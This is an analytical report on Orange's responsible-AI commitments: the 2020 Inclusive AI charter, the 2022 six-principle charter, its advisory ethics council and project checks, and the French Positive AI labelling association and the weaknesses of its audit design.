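# Orange's responsible AI principles and the French Positive AI label

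## What has Orange promised about its use of AI?

Orange is a French telecommunications group that sells mobile, fibre and business services in Europe, Africa and the Middle East. In April 2020 it launched the International Charter for Inclusive AI with Arborus, an organisation that works for gender equality. Orange's own Data and Artificial Intelligence Ethical Charter (the 2022 charter) followed in November 2022. Its French business also helped to found Positive AI, an association that set out to audit companies and award them a label. All of these steps were voluntary, and most of the public information about them comes from the organisations involved.

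Orange has 340 million customers in 26 countries, including those of the Spanish operator MasOrange. About 34 million are in France and nearly 180 million in Africa and the Middle East. Orange's revenues were 40.4 billion euros in 2025. The French state is the largest shareholder. Together with the public investment bank Bpifrance, it held 22.95% of the capital at the end of 2025, according to Orange's *Our dividend distribution policy*. Bpifrance sold a 2.5% stake on 31 July 2026, leaving the two with 20.4% of the shares and about 27% of the votes, according to Reuters' *French state cuts Orange stake, remains largest shareholder*.

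An operator like Orange can use AI almost anywhere in its business. In 2020 Orange's head of diversity, Delphine Pouponneau, said that the group was introducing it in customer relations and finance, studying it for network supervision, and planning to use it later to predict faults. Operators also use AI to recommend offers, detect fraud and estimate whether a customer who wants a phone on credit will pay. Mistakes in these uses carry very different risks, from wasting a technician's morning on a healthy antenna to denying someone a contract because of a wrong credit score. Orange also sells AI through its corporate branch, Orange Business, which offers image recognition, called Computer Vision, and a generative AI service called Live Intelligence.

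### The European rules behind the promises

Orange's charter follows closely a list that a group of outside advisers wrote for the European Commission. The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019, and in them it set seven requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: a system should support people's rights and choices, and should not limit or misguide their autonomy.
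- Technical robustness and safety: it should be secure and reliable, and able to cope with errors.
- Privacy and data governance: people should keep control over data about themselves.
- Transparency: others should be able to trace how a system works, and people should know when they are dealing with one.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: it should avoid unfair bias and be usable by people of all abilities.
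- Societal and environmental well-being: society at large and the environment count among those with a stake in the system.
- Accountability: someone must answer for the system and its results, and there must be mechanisms to ensure it.

SCL's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) gives more detailed wording on oversight and robustness, and the European Audiovisual Observatory gives more on well-being and accountability. The requirements were not legally binding. In July 2020, as its mandate ended, the expert group turned them into a self-assessment checklist for developers and users of AI.

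The Orange executive Mari-Noëlle Jégo-Laveissière was a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, which the Commission formed in 2018. In an interview before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Roxane Adle-Aiguier, who manages the work of Orange's ethics council, wrongly said that Jégo-Laveissière was a member in 2016. The European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018) reports that the Commission called for applications on 9 March 2018 and announced 52 members on 14 June, chosen from nearly 500 applicants. The Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) list Jégo-Laveissière among the members who sent apologies for the first meeting on 27 June.

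It is harder to say how much credit Orange can take for the guidelines. In 2021 Orange wrote that it had helped to produce recommendations for them, a modest claim for one of the group's 52 members. Adle-Aiguier went further and described the group's work as the foundation of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. The European Commission partly supports this, as it describes the seven requirements as a guide for its later legislation. But that applies to the group as a whole, and neither the appointment notice nor the minutes of the first meeting show what Orange's member contributed.

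The AI Act now regulates some of what Orange's promises cover. It bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for others according to their risk. *Intelligence artificielle* (Wery, 2026) explains that the duties also depend on a company's role: a provider puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer uses one in its work. Orange can be either, depending on the system. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make chatbots disclose that they are machines, unless this is obvious, and deployers have had to label deepfakes. A breach can cost up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Orange, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about 1.2 billion euros. The heavier duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December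 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the law lists, such as scoring a person's credit, and the later one is for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules.

### The Inclusive AI charter of 2020

Orange's first public text on AI ethics, the international charter for inclusive AI, dealt only with discrimination. Orange's website gives two dates for the charter, and its page on lobbying says Orange signed it with Arborus in 2025. The correct date is 21 April 2020. Arborus' *Launch of the first international charter for inclusive AI* (2020), issued that day, names Orange among the first signatories, along with Camfil, Danone, EDF, L'Oréal, Metro and Sodexo. The trade publication ActuIA gives the same launch date and counted about a hundred signatories a year later.

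Signatories make seven commitments. They promise to promote diversity in their AI teams, to find ways to assess and respond to discrimination caused by biased data, and to keep their data verified and traceable. They also promise to train designers and developers about stereotypes. They agree to raise awareness of bias among colleagues who use AI in fields such as recruitment, finance or marketing, and to write checkpoints into the specifications of AI projects. Finally, they agree to choose and re-evaluate suppliers so that the whole chain is free of discrimination, and to introduce and keep adapting controls on AI systems.

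These undertakings are fairly practical, since an auditor could check whether a specification includes a checkpoint. The signatories did not set out how much bias is acceptable or what happens to a company that does nothing. Arborus and Orange present the charter as a first step towards GEEIS-AI, a separate label on equality in AI that requires an audit.

Orange helped to write the charter it signed. It is a founding member of the Arborus endowment fund, and both organisations name Jégo-Laveissière, then Orange's deputy chief executive, and Cristina Lunghi, Arborus's founder, as the charter's two initiators. Asked how such a charter could work without European rules on AI, Pouponneau pointed to the existing law on personal data, warned against slowing the sector down when it faced Chinese and American competitors, and said that incentives and education were better than coercion. She favoured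 certification, with an outside body to verify progress.

### The six principles of the 2022 charter

Orange announced the broader text two and a half years later, on 15 November 2022 (Orange, 2022). It presented the text as the work of its Data and AI Ethics Council, an advisory body of outside experts, and said the text would apply to the whole group and all its subsidiaries. The announcement gives only the six principles. The full French version also lists, under each principle, one or more facts meant to support it. Five of these eleven facts concern AI or algorithms, and the other six describe general company policy.

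| Principle in the 2022 charter | Matching European requirement | Facts listed | About AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and social well-being | Societal and environmental well-being | 3 | 0 |
| Human autonomy and supervision | Human agency and oversight | 2 | 1 |
| Equity, diversity and non-discrimination | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 2 | 1 |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy and data governance | 1 | 0 |
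| Robustness and security | Technical robustness and safety | 2 | 2 |
| Transparency and a chain of responsibility | Transparency; accountability | 1 | 1 |

The headings of Orange's principles include all seven European requirements, with transparency and accountability combined in the last one, but the facts under those headings vary a good deal in what they add.

Orange's first promise is to contribute to environmental goals and the well-being of society. In support, it cites its target of carbon neutrality by 2040, despite the rapid growth of data on its networks. It also cites its seat on the board of the Global Network Initiative, which defends free expression and privacy, and an online human rights course available in more than 90% of the group's countries. It commits to reducing inequalities in access to digital tools and in the skills to use them. None of this is specific to AI, and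 the charter does not address the obvious AI question under this heading, which is how much energy the models consume. Orange Business has since gone further. Its *Promoting access to responsible digital solutions* describes a calculator that estimates the carbon impact of its generative AI products.

Orange next promises that AI will respect people's autonomy and needs and operate under human supervision. In support, it says that it promotes digital technology that preserves human autonomy, notably where AI enters the workplace. It also says that some 34,000 employees design, deploy, supervise and maintain its infrastructure, but these are network staff who supervise the network, so the figure does not show that people supervise its AI. Orange does not say here who can overrule an AI system's decision, or when a person must review one before it takes effect.

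On equity, diversity and non-discrimination, Orange states as general policy that equal opportunity and the employment of disabled people are strategic priorities. On AI specifically, it says that it recruits people with varied profiles so that its systems reflect more than one view of the world, and that it has received the GEEIS-AI label. Varied teams may well notice problems that uniform ones miss, but this promise is about who builds the systems. The 2020 Inclusive AI charter went further on the systems themselves, with commitments on assessing biased data and on checkpoints that Orange did not carry over into the 2022 text.

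For privacy, the charter relies on an internal personal data policy that binds every Orange entity, along with staff, suppliers and subcontractors, regardless of location or jurisdiction. EU law already requires much of this. The policy probably matters more elsewhere, because customers in countries with weak data protection are at least covered by the group's own rules. But the policy is general, and the charter does not address questions specific to AI, such as which customer data Orange may use to train a model.

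Of Orange's principles, robustness and security is the most specific to AI. Orange says that, from the design phase on, its group-wide security policy protects the integrity of its algorithms and the data they use. It also says it checks the robustness of its AI systems, according to need and risk, so that they keep working in degraded conditions.

Under the last principle, Orange commits to communicating clearly about the purpose of its AI systems and setting up a clear chain of responsibility. The only supporting fact is that the group "aims" to be transparent with customers about purpose. That would tell customers what a system is for, but not how it reached a decision or even that it made one. No fact supports the commitment to a chain of responsibility, and the charter does not name the post that holds final responsibility. The AI Act is now more precise than the charter on chatbots.

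### An objection about security

In March 2021, before the 2022 charter existed, the analyst Patrick Donegan of the research firm HardenStance questioned whether principles of this sort could hold. Orange had just announced its ethics council, which Donegan welcomed in an article for Light Reading, a telecom news site. But he argued that most work on AI ethics assumes good design determines how a system will behave, which is true only until somebody breaks in and reprograms it. He also argued that companies were collaborating far less on the security of AI than on its ethics. He suggested that Orange join the group on securing AI at ETSI, the European telecom standards body, which BT chaired and which already included Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica.

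The fifth principle partly answers Donegan. Orange included security in its ethics charter alongside fairness and privacy, and listed algorithms among the things to protect. Donegan could fairly reply that little of this was new. The charter's link to the security policy points to a file labelled 2019, at what appears to be an address on Orange's internal network, so the policy seems to predate his article and outside readers cannot consult it there. The charter also does not mention attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with a model's training data, or promise that anyone will try to break a system before launch. Orange does promise to take part in standards work, but it does not name a standards body.

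His objection also has a limit. The other five principles mean nothing without security, but a perfectly secure system can still be unfair. One of his own examples of AI gone wrong is facial recognition that works less well on darker skin, which can happen without any hacking.

### What the charter leaves open

At the end of the document, Orange promises to turn its principles into rules of action suited to each region and culture, within the bounds of democratic principles. It also promises to give its subsidiaries tools, methods and training. Orange will track over time whether its measures work, report on this to the council, and share what it learns inside and outside the company.

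Orange's commitments leave out much that a reader might expect. They set no threshold, such as an error rate or a gap between groups of customers, beyond which Orange would withdraw a system. They rule out no use of AI, not even one that the AI Act has since banned. The only date they give is 2040, for the carbon target. The charter sets no penalty for managers who ignore it and gives customers no way to complain under it. Progress reports go to the council, and Orange does not promise to make them public. The European Commission's experts had anticipated this difficulty at their first meeting, where they agreed that an ethical framework must be workable in practice and discussed the need for mechanisms to make sure that people follow it, according to the Commission's minutes.

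There is a decent case for the charter's general wording. Orange says that the principles apply in a manner suited to the purpose of each system, and a single threshold could hardly suit both a fault detector and a credit score. Orange also operates in 26 countries, which differ in their laws and in what they consider sensitive. Steve Jarrett, who leads Orange's work on data and AI, makes a similar point in GSMA's *Governance model for ethical AI*, where he describes local ethics referents who adapt methods and tools in each country. General wording also stays relevant for longer. OpenAI released ChatGPT fifteen days after Orange published the charter, and a detailed list of permitted and forbidden uses from that November would have needed rewriting almost at once. Orange Business could instead tie its later rules for generative AI to the existing charter, alongside EU law and the EU AI Pact,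 a set of voluntary pledges.

The argument is a better reason for having general principles than for having no fixed minimum. The AI Act also varies its requirements by use, yet it includes bans and fines. The charter matters more than a European reader might suppose, because more than half of Orange's customers live in Africa and the Middle East, where the AI Act gives them little or no protection.

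Orange's *Ethical AI, our signature* states that the company develops 100% of its new AI solutions according to the charter's principles. Because the charter sets no threshold and rules out no use, it is difficult to say what a system would have to do to fall outside that figure. The figure is meaningful only if Orange has stricter rules in the procedures its project teams must follow.

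## How does Orange check its AI projects against the principles?

Orange checks its AI projects at two levels. The Data and AI Ethics Council advises top management and studies selected cases. Within the business, project teams, committees and ethics officers apply the group's guidelines day to day. Almost everything known about these checks comes from Orange, much of it from two interviews in January 2024 and February 2025.

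### The Data and AI Ethics Council

Orange created the Council in March 2021 with eleven members from outside the company. In its announcement, Orange listed three legal scholars (Caroline Lequesne-Roth, Claire Levallois-Barth and Winston Maxwell), the philosopher Mark Hunyadi, the physicist Etienne Klein and the roboticist Raja Chatila. The others were Lê Nguyên Hoang, who studies the security of algorithms; Cécile Dejoux, who teaches management; Jean-Noël Lafargue, a lecturer who writes about digital culture; Sasha Rubel, a specialist in responsible AI; and Françoise Soulié-Fogelman, an AI consultant. According to Orange's *Data and AI Ethics Council*, Soulié-Fogelman had also sat on the European Commission's expert group. That may help explain why the charter, which the Council drafted, follows the group's seven requirements so closely.

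Ten of the eleven are still members. Orange's current page about the Council lists Anne Bouverot in place of Rubel. Bouverot chairs the board of the École Normale Supérieure and used to run the GSMA, the trade body of mobile operators. She also co-chairs the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, France's national council on AI and digital technology, according to its *Trombinoscope*. Orange spoke of ten advisers in February 2025, so she probably joined after that.

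Orange said in 2021 that employees, customer representatives and people outside the company can ask the Council to study a case. The Council then drafts recommendations and sends them to the Executive Committee (the chief executive and twelve other senior managers), which decides whether to approve them. The Council can also give opinions on future uses of AI. Orange's example of a suitable question was whether analysing network data to find a fault in a customer's video service might invade that customer's privacy. Neither of Orange's pages on the Council explains how an outsider would submit a case, and Orange has not described a case submitted by an outsider.

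The Council's remit excludes regulatory obligations, so a favourable opinion does not mean that a product complies with the AI Act.

The Council's first chair was Stéphane Richard, Orange's chairman and chief executive at the time, according to Arborus' *Orange creates a Data and AI Ethics Council* (2021). By November 2022, Michaël Trabbia, the chief technology and innovation officer, held the chair "by delegation", according to Orange's announcement of the charter. Trabbia now runs Orange Wholesale, and Bruno Zerbib is technology chief, according to Orange's *2025 Yearbook*. Orange names no chair on its current page. Zerbib holds the role if it stayed with the technology post, but that is a guess.

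### How independent is the Council?

The members have good credentials for independence. Most are academics whose careers do not depend on Orange, and several study subjects that a telecom company might prefer they not discuss, such as surveillance and facial recognition. Bouverot is closer to the industry than the others. Orange does not state on its Council pages whether members are paid or how long they serve. Ten founding members have stayed, which might mean that Orange listens to them or that they have not challenged it much.

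The Council is less independent than its members, because whoever chairs a committee usually has a large say in what it discusses and when. Of its chairs, Richard was responsible for the whole company, while Trabbia had a more direct interest in the outcome because he led the technology division, which develops much of the AI that the Council might question.

The Council also cannot stop a project, though Orange makes this clearer in some texts than in others. In the 2022 charter, Orange says that it set up the Council and an internal governance system to guide and evaluate how the principles work in practice. The charter does not use the word "advisory", so someone who read only that text could think the Council was a supervisor with powers of its own. In the announcement of the same day, Orange called the Council an advisory body but also said that the charter would take effect under its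 supervision. In the interview of February 2025, Adle-Aiguier, who manages the Council's work, said that it issues "advisory opinions" to the Executive Committee.

Those opinions appear to be unpublished. Orange's current page on the Council links to the charter but not to any opinion. On its page *Protecting people in the age of AI*, Orange says it shares the Council's studies with its ethics officers and with the entities that use the systems studied. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the Council has objected or the Executive Committee has overruled it.

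A confidential adviser still has advantages. The Council can see real projects and sends its recommendations directly to people who can change them. An academic outside the company could not examine a credit-scoring system before launch, because Orange would be unlikely to share its plans with someone who meant to publish them. Confidentiality may also make the Council and Orange franker with each other. Orange could still publish how many opinions the Council gives each year, and how many of them management accepted, without revealing anything about a product.

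### The checks on a project

A project's first check comes long before it reaches the Council, and some projects may never reach it. In Orange's *Artificial intelligence and ethics* (2024), Laetitia Orsini-Sharps, who headed the consumer business, said that every project using AI must pass a "Responsible AI" milestone early in its development. She had just been talking about Orange France, so she may not have meant the whole group. She did not explain what a team must show at the milestone, who approves it, or whether a project has ever failed.

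An early check lets a team change a design before building it, when changes are easier. But it can miss some problems, because the team may not yet have its final data and cannot know how customers will respond. David Giblas, deputy chief executive of the insurer Malakoff Humanis, said in the same interview that models can drift and develop biases over time. His company verifies projects' results in an incubation phase before launch, and a committee reviews the results of new projects twice a year. Orsini-Sharps did not describe a later check like these at Orange.

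Orange France also has an ethics committee, which met every three months as of January 2024. Orsini-Sharps described its job as measuring the company's maturity and deciding on the next steps, so it seems to review the programme more than individual projects.

Outside France, ethics officers are responsible for this work. Each country had one by February 2025, according to Émilie Sirvent-Hien, who leads Orange's research programme on ethical AI. Her researchers write guidelines and methods, the Council reviews them, and the ethics officers put them into use. How well this works depends largely on how much authority the officers have over local managers with launch dates to meet, which Orange has not described.

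Orange trains its staff as well. In January 2024 it had three courses:

- Ethical Leaders, two hours, for top management
- Fundamentals, three hours, for business managers
- a three-day course for data experts

By February 2025, Orange had added awareness training for employees and a first online course on the AI Act. The *2025 Yearbook* reports that 60,000 of 123,500 employees have had AI training. It does not separate ethics from other AI training, so the number who have studied the charter could be much smaller. Orange also reports more than 100,000 users of Dinootoo, an AI tool for its staff. If both figures cover the same workforce, at least 40,000 people use the tool without any AI training.

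Adle-Aiguier said in February 2025 that Orange was including clauses on AI ethics in its purchasing agreements with suppliers, as it already did for social and environmental responsibility. Orange reports that 87% of the new supplier contracts it signed in 2025 had a clause on social and environmental responsibility, but it gives no figure for AI ethics clauses.

Orange tracks this work by counting its AI systems, the employees it has trained, and the use cases and projects that its divisions have analysed for ethics. These indicators measure activity, so they would improve if a division analysed twice as many projects, even if it changed none of them. Counts of projects that teams altered, delayed or dropped would be more informative. Publishing the existing figures would still be useful, because anyone could then divide the number of projects analysed by the number of systems in use to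 see how much of Orange's AI has been reviewed.

The GSMA recommends a similar arrangement to its industry. In its model, "champions" in the business units assess the risks first, an ethics committee advises on harder cases, and an executive board decides cases that pose a serious danger to people, society or the environment. Orange has people at each of these levels. The GSMA also recommends clear rules on responsibility, with internal and external audits as a last line of defence. Orange has not explained what degree of risk obliges a project team to refer a case upwards, and without such a rule, the teams most confident in their own judgement are the least likely to ask for help.

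### The cases Orange has described

The most concrete review that Orange attributes to the Council concerns Computer Vision, Orange Business's image recognition service. Adle-Aiguier said in 2025 that the Council had checked seven uses of the service against the ethical principles. Reviewing individual uses is sensible because the same software can count boxes in a warehouse or follow a person through a shop. But Orange did not name the seven uses or report what the Council asked it to change.

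Adle-Aiguier called the Council's validation an advantage and a guarantee of quality for customers. This gives Orange Business a commercial reason to seek a review, which may do more for ethics than an instruction from headquarters, but it also gives Orange a reason to want a favourable result. Customers who rely on the guarantee cannot read the opinion behind it, and would need to know whether their own use was among the seven.

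Orange has since promoted Live Recognition, a product that would make a good test. It compares two photographs and produces a similarity score in about a second, so that a bank or hospital can verify someone's identity. It runs on a single PC without an internet connection, which is good for privacy but doesn't by itself fix facial recognition's lower accuracy on darker skin. The *2025 Yearbook* presents the product without mentioning a review by the Council or error rates for different groups of people.

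In 2023 the Council also studied AI in telecom networks, credit scoring, customer relations and generative AI. Orange has published the topics but apparently not the findings. The topics are encouraging because they cover both the core of the business and the uses most likely to hurt someone. Adle-Aiguier said the Council's work also included recommendations for customer relations staff, but she did not describe them.

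Credit scoring matters especially in Africa. Orange Money, the group's mobile payment service, had 47 million monthly users at the end of 2025. It works with the fintech company JUMO to lend to individuals and small businesses, including people banks have turned away. Such lenders have to estimate who will repay. Orange has not said whether the Council's study covered these loans.

Orsini-Sharps said in a January 2024 interview that Orange does not use generative AI for content or to create images or videos of people who do not exist. This shows that Orange can set a clear limit, although a remark in an interview is easier to abandon than a written policy.

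### The television recommender

Orsini-Sharps also gave the best example of a system that Orange changed. Orange had to correct the software it uses to recommend packages of television channels so that sport "was not gendered". She said the change increased sales to new audiences, but she did not explain how the bias arose or how Orange removed it.

The likely cause is that the software learns from past sales. If men bought most of the sports packages, it will offer sport mainly to men. Women then see fewer offers and buy fewer packages, so the next round of data appears to confirm that they are not interested.

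It is harder to decide what a fair recommender would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Orange has 1,000 female and 1,000 male customers, and that 200 of the women and 400 of the men would buy a sports package if they saw an offer. Compare two possible systems:

| Invented example | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Women who get the offer | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Men who get the offer | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
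| Interested women who get it | 160 of 200 (80%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Interested men who get it | 320 of 400 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

One common measure of fairness, demographic parity, requires the system to make the offer to the same share of each group. System B passes and System A fails, because A makes the offer to men twice as often as to women. Another measure, equal opportunity, requires the system to reach the same share of the people in each group who would want the package. System A passes this test and System B fails, because B misses 40% of the interested men and only 10% of the interested women.

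Starting from System A, Orange could satisfy both measures by making 200 more offers to women, which would raise the women's share to 40%. But to keep the second measure equal, all 200 offers would have to go to women who do not want sport.

The case for equal opportunity is that it respects what customers want. If fewer women than men care for sports channels, making equal numbers of offers will annoy some people and overlook others. The case for demographic parity is that Orange does not know what customers want, because its data come from years in which women saw fewer offers. Suppose that 300 women would enjoy the package, but the data wrongly class 100 of them as uninterested. System A makes the offer to only 5% of the women classed as uninterested, so it reaches about 165 of the 300, or 55%, compared with 80% of the interested men. The system would look fair only because the data were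 wrong. The new sales that Orsini-Sharps reported suggest that Orange's data may have had this flaw.

Orange might also have done something simpler, such as removing customers' gender from the data. Removing it doesn't guarantee either result, because viewing habits can reveal gender well enough for the software to keep treating men and women differently.

The charter's principle of equity, diversity and non-discrimination is compatible with either measure, so Orange must choose one for each system, and the right choice may vary. A bad television offer wastes a moment of a customer's time. In credit, equal approval rates could mean lending to people who cannot repay, while equal treatment of those who seem likely to repay could preserve past injustice reflected in the data. Orange has not published which measure it used for television, or whether its guidelines cover this choice.

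### Models that Orange did not train

Orange's AI work has grown considerably since executives described these checks. Usman Javaid succeeded Steve Jarrett as Chief AI Officer on 1 September 2026 and reports to Zerbib. The job is to speed up and expand the group's use of AI, including AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy. When Orange announced the appointment, it repeated its aim of generating more than 600 million euros in value from AI by 2028. It mentioned trust and responsibility in general terms, but not the Council, and set no target for the ethics checks. If Zerbib does chair the Council, the same executive oversees both the expansion of AI and the body that advises on its limits.

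Javaid came from Orange Business, where he had run products and marketing since April 2023. Orange now depends on other companies' models for products such as Live Intelligence, the division's generative AI service. On 17 November 2026, Orange Business launched a Protected Mode for Live Intelligence, which keeps customers' data and the models in France. *Orange's Protected Mode runs OpenAI and Qwen models, not Anthropic's* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mode offers models from Mistral, LightOn, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen. A separate Open Mode includes Anthropic's models and runs outside Orange's infrastructure, in Europe or Switzerland. Orange has also demonstrated a television set-top box with a voice assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.

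Some of Orange's promises can hardly apply to models built by other companies. Recruiting varied teams at Orange does not change who built the model. Orange cannot trace training data that it has never seen, and its security policy could not have protected that data from tampering. Supplier clauses might oblige a model's maker to disclose more, but Orange is a small customer for a company like OpenAI and may struggle to obtain them. Models that anyone can download, such as many of Qwen's, may come with only a licence and no negotiated contract.

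Other checks still work. At the milestone, a team can ask what a service is for, which customers it might harm and whether it needs a generative model. Orange can test a model without knowing how its maker trained it, for instance by sending it the same loan application under a man's name and a woman's and comparing the answers. The Council could advise against offering a particular model, and its 2023 study of generative AI presumably gave it some relevant knowledge.

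Orange Business told Constantin that it regularly updates its choice of models. A service that passed an early milestone with one model may be running on a different one a few months later, so Orange would need to repeat its tests with every change. Orange has not said publicly whether it does so.

Privacy also makes monitoring harder. Orange keeps no customer data from Live Intelligence in either mode and trains no models on it. This protects customers but leaves Orange with little evidence of how the models behave in use. The people best placed to notice a biased or harmful answer work for the service's more than 150 customers, all of them outside Orange, so its training courses and ethics officers don't reach them.

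## What is the Positive AI label, and what became of it?

The Positive AI label is a mark for companies that pass an outside audit of how they manage and build AI. Its founders said they would award it from 2023, and they were still promoting it in 2024. However, a limited search found no announcement that any company, including Orange, had received it.

### How the association began

In an interview Orange published in January 2024, Laetitia Orsini-Sharps, its head of consumer business, traced the idea to 2020, when the four founding companies' chief data officers met while the European Commission was working out the foundations of AI ethics. They wanted a place to discuss the Commission's recommendations and practical tools for applying them. The companies joined forces in early 2022 and founded a non-profit association, Positive AI, in June. It launched publicly on 17 November (Positive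 AI, 2022), two days after Orange announced its own charter.

The founders were the cosmetics maker L'Oréal, the insurer Malakoff Humanis, Orange France, and BCG GAMMA, the data science and AI unit of Boston Consulting Group. Orange joined through its French business, so the commitment may not have extended to the rest of the group. Orsini-Sharps, the association's first president, said she wanted the label to become a reference in France and Europe. David Giblas of Malakoff Humanis had succeeded her by January 2024.

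The founders used a BCG survey to explain why companies needed the association. In it, 84% of companies said responsible AI should be a priority, but only 16% had a mature programme. BCG sells advice on AI, so it benefits when companies believe they are behind. The founders did not say in their announcement how many companies BCG had surveyed or what counted as mature.

They blamed the gap partly on a lack of practical tools. That may be right, but it is easy to tell a surveyor that responsible AI should be a priority, while a programme takes staff and money. A good questionnaire would help companies that lack tools. The better argument for a label is that companies with no reason to spend the money need something that customers will reward.

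### The reference framework

The association's basic tool is a list of questions, which it calls a reference framework. The founders built it on the principles of the European Commission and gave priority to three areas at launch:

- Fairness: preventing discrimination that comes from either the data or the algorithm.
- Transparency and explainability: making data and algorithms accessible, understandable and explainable, "or at least" interpretable and reproducible.
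- Human intervention: making sure that an organisation can supervise automated decisions and correct them.

The framework is more precise about human intervention than Orange's 2022 charter, in which the company promises supervision but does not specify who can overrule a system. Giblas gave an example from insurance in the 2024 interview, saying that a person, never an AI system, must make decisions about checks on employees who are off sick.

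The words "or at least" weaken the second priority. Roughly, a system is explainable if the company can give reasons for a decision that the person affected would understand. It is interpretable if the company's specialists can follow how the inputs lead to the result, and reproducible if the same inputs give the same result again. A credit score could meet the lower standard and still leave a rejected customer with no idea why they were turned down.

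This wording also suits older AI better than the generative AI that Orange Business now sells. Generative models often give different answers to the same question, and a company that uses another firm's model usually has no access to its training data. An auditor who applied the launch text strictly would have trouble approving a service like Live Intelligence.

Four of the Commission's seven requirements were not priorities at launch: robustness and safety, privacy, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The analyst Patrick Donegan had criticised Orange's ethics work for neglecting security, and his criticism could also apply to these priorities. By January 2024, Giblas was describing a set of questions on governance and all seven requirements. The association may have widened the framework, or it may have included the other questions from the start with less emphasis.

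Each question refers to tools that can help a company act on its answer. To take an invented example, one question might be whether a company compares its system's results for men and women. A company that doesn't would find methods for doing so among those tools. If Orange had asked this about its television recommender, it could have noticed early that the software was treating sport as a men's product. It would still have had to choose a measure of fairness, and unless the framework specifies one, two companies could both answer "yes" while using different measures.

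A company can use the questions without seeking the label. Giblas said they let companies compare how they stand, and the association also runs webinars and workshops. It developed training with the company DataScientest for leaders, data experts and other employees, according to Motherbase's *Positive AI*, a business database page that reproduces the association's description of itself. This help may be worth more than the label to a company with no AI ethics staff.

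### The audit

The label is the last step. Giblas said that an independent outside body audits both a company's governance and the models it uses. Orsini-Sharps said that the audit makes it easier to understand what a company still needs to do.

These two purposes can conflict. An audit that helps a company improve works best when staff speak openly about problems, but they have a reason to hide problems if the audit also decides a public award. The description on Motherbase leans towards improvement, presenting the label as recognition of a company's efforts and "continuous improvement process". A company could improve every year from a poor start and still run an unfair system, but customers who saw the label would probably assume the company had reached a certain standard.

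The founders have not named the auditor in their main public statements. They also have not given the label's levels, scoring method, price or period of validity, and a limited search found none of these details elsewhere. The period of validity matters because models drift, as Giblas had warned, and a label without an expiry date would soon provide little information about the systems in use.

The choice of which models to audit matters even more, and the founders have not said who makes it. A company like Orange runs too many AI systems for an auditor to examine them all closely. If the company chooses, it will be tempted to submit a harmless fault detector and leave out a credit-scoring model. Letting the auditor choose even a small sample gives every project team a reason to prepare.

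Another French label, ADEL, shows what a company can disclose. The insurer CNP Assurances announced that its AI service platforms and those of its subsidiary Diwise had obtained the label, with a score of 76 out of 100 and a silver medal. It named the auditor, GoodAlgo, and said that the label covers the structure of the platforms but not the underlying algorithms. This is a large omission, but readers can see it because the company disclosed it.

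### Founders who wrote their own test

The obvious weakness in Positive AI's design is that its founders helped write a test they could then take. This is a problem even if nobody cheats, because people who write questions about good practice naturally start from what their own companies do or plan to do, and may not think to ask about the rest. Orange had been in a similar position with the Inclusive AI charter, which it helped write and then signed.

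The association had two protections against this. The outside auditor was one, although its independence would depend partly on who hired and paid it. The other was a committee of three independent experts, whom the association named in public:

| Expert | Position given at the launch | On Orange's Council |
|---|---|---|
| Raja Chatila | Emeritus professor of robotics, AI and ethics, Sorbonne University | Yes |
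| Caroline Lequesne Roth | Lecturer in public law, Université Côte d'Azur | Yes |
| Bertrand Braunschweig | Scientific coordinator of Confiance.ai, a French programme on trustworthy AI | No |

Two of the three therefore also advised Orange, as members of the Council that drafted its charter. This doesn't mean they would have favoured the company. Both are academics with reputations to protect, France has few specialists in the field, and the auditor would have made the assessment. But someone who had overlooked a problem in Orange's charter could easily overlook it again in the framework. Orange would have gained more from a second committee whose members had never worked on its principles and could have raised different doubts.

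The experts' powers were also modest. The association said their advice would allow it to enrich the framework and the assessment methods, but did not say they could block a change, choose the auditor or refuse an award.

There is still a strong case for involving companies in drafting the questions. The Commission's requirements are broad, and people who have tried to apply them to a recommender or an insurance claim know where they become vague. They also know which records a project team keeps, and therefore what an auditor can realistically ask to see. The mix of industries may have helped too, since a habit that seems normal in telecoms might look odd to an insurer. The case for leaving companies in charge of the final text is weaker. Publishing the full list of questions with the pass mark would have let outsiders judge whether the test was too easy.

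### What happened after the launch

The association was active and visible in its first years. Malakoff Humanis' *VivaTech 2023* (2023), issued for the Paris technology fair in June, lists Positive AI's offerings as a label, the framework, a community and training. Orange gave the association a day on its stand at the fair. Malakoff Humanis' *VivaTech 2024* (2024) lists the same offerings and announces a round table on putting responsible AI into practice. Its speakers included Orange's Émilie Sirvent-Hien and people from La Poste and Giskard.

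Malakoff Humanis did not say in either year that it held the label. By the January 2024 interview, the label should have been available for a year, but neither the association's current president nor its former one mentioned a company that had earned it when they discussed it there. On its page about responsible digital services, Orange Business highlights being the first company to receive a different award, the GEEIS-AI label. The figures beside that claim do not include the Positive AI label.

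Companies that earn an AI label usually announce it, because publicity is a large part of why they seek one. Orange and Malakoff Humanis had good reason to mention an award while they were promoting the scheme, so they probably did not hold the label at the time. The lack of an announcement is weaker evidence about other companies and later years. A smaller member may have passed an audit with little publicity, and a record may exist on the association's website or in a founder's annual report.

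Membership grew beyond the founders. The technology services company Sopra Steria (2025) announced in January 2025 that it had joined in October 2024 and renewed its membership for 2025. It described an association of companies of all sizes and sectors, but did not say how many there were or mention the label. The association says it has a community of several hundred experts, but many of them could come from the four large founders, so the figure does not show how many companies are members.

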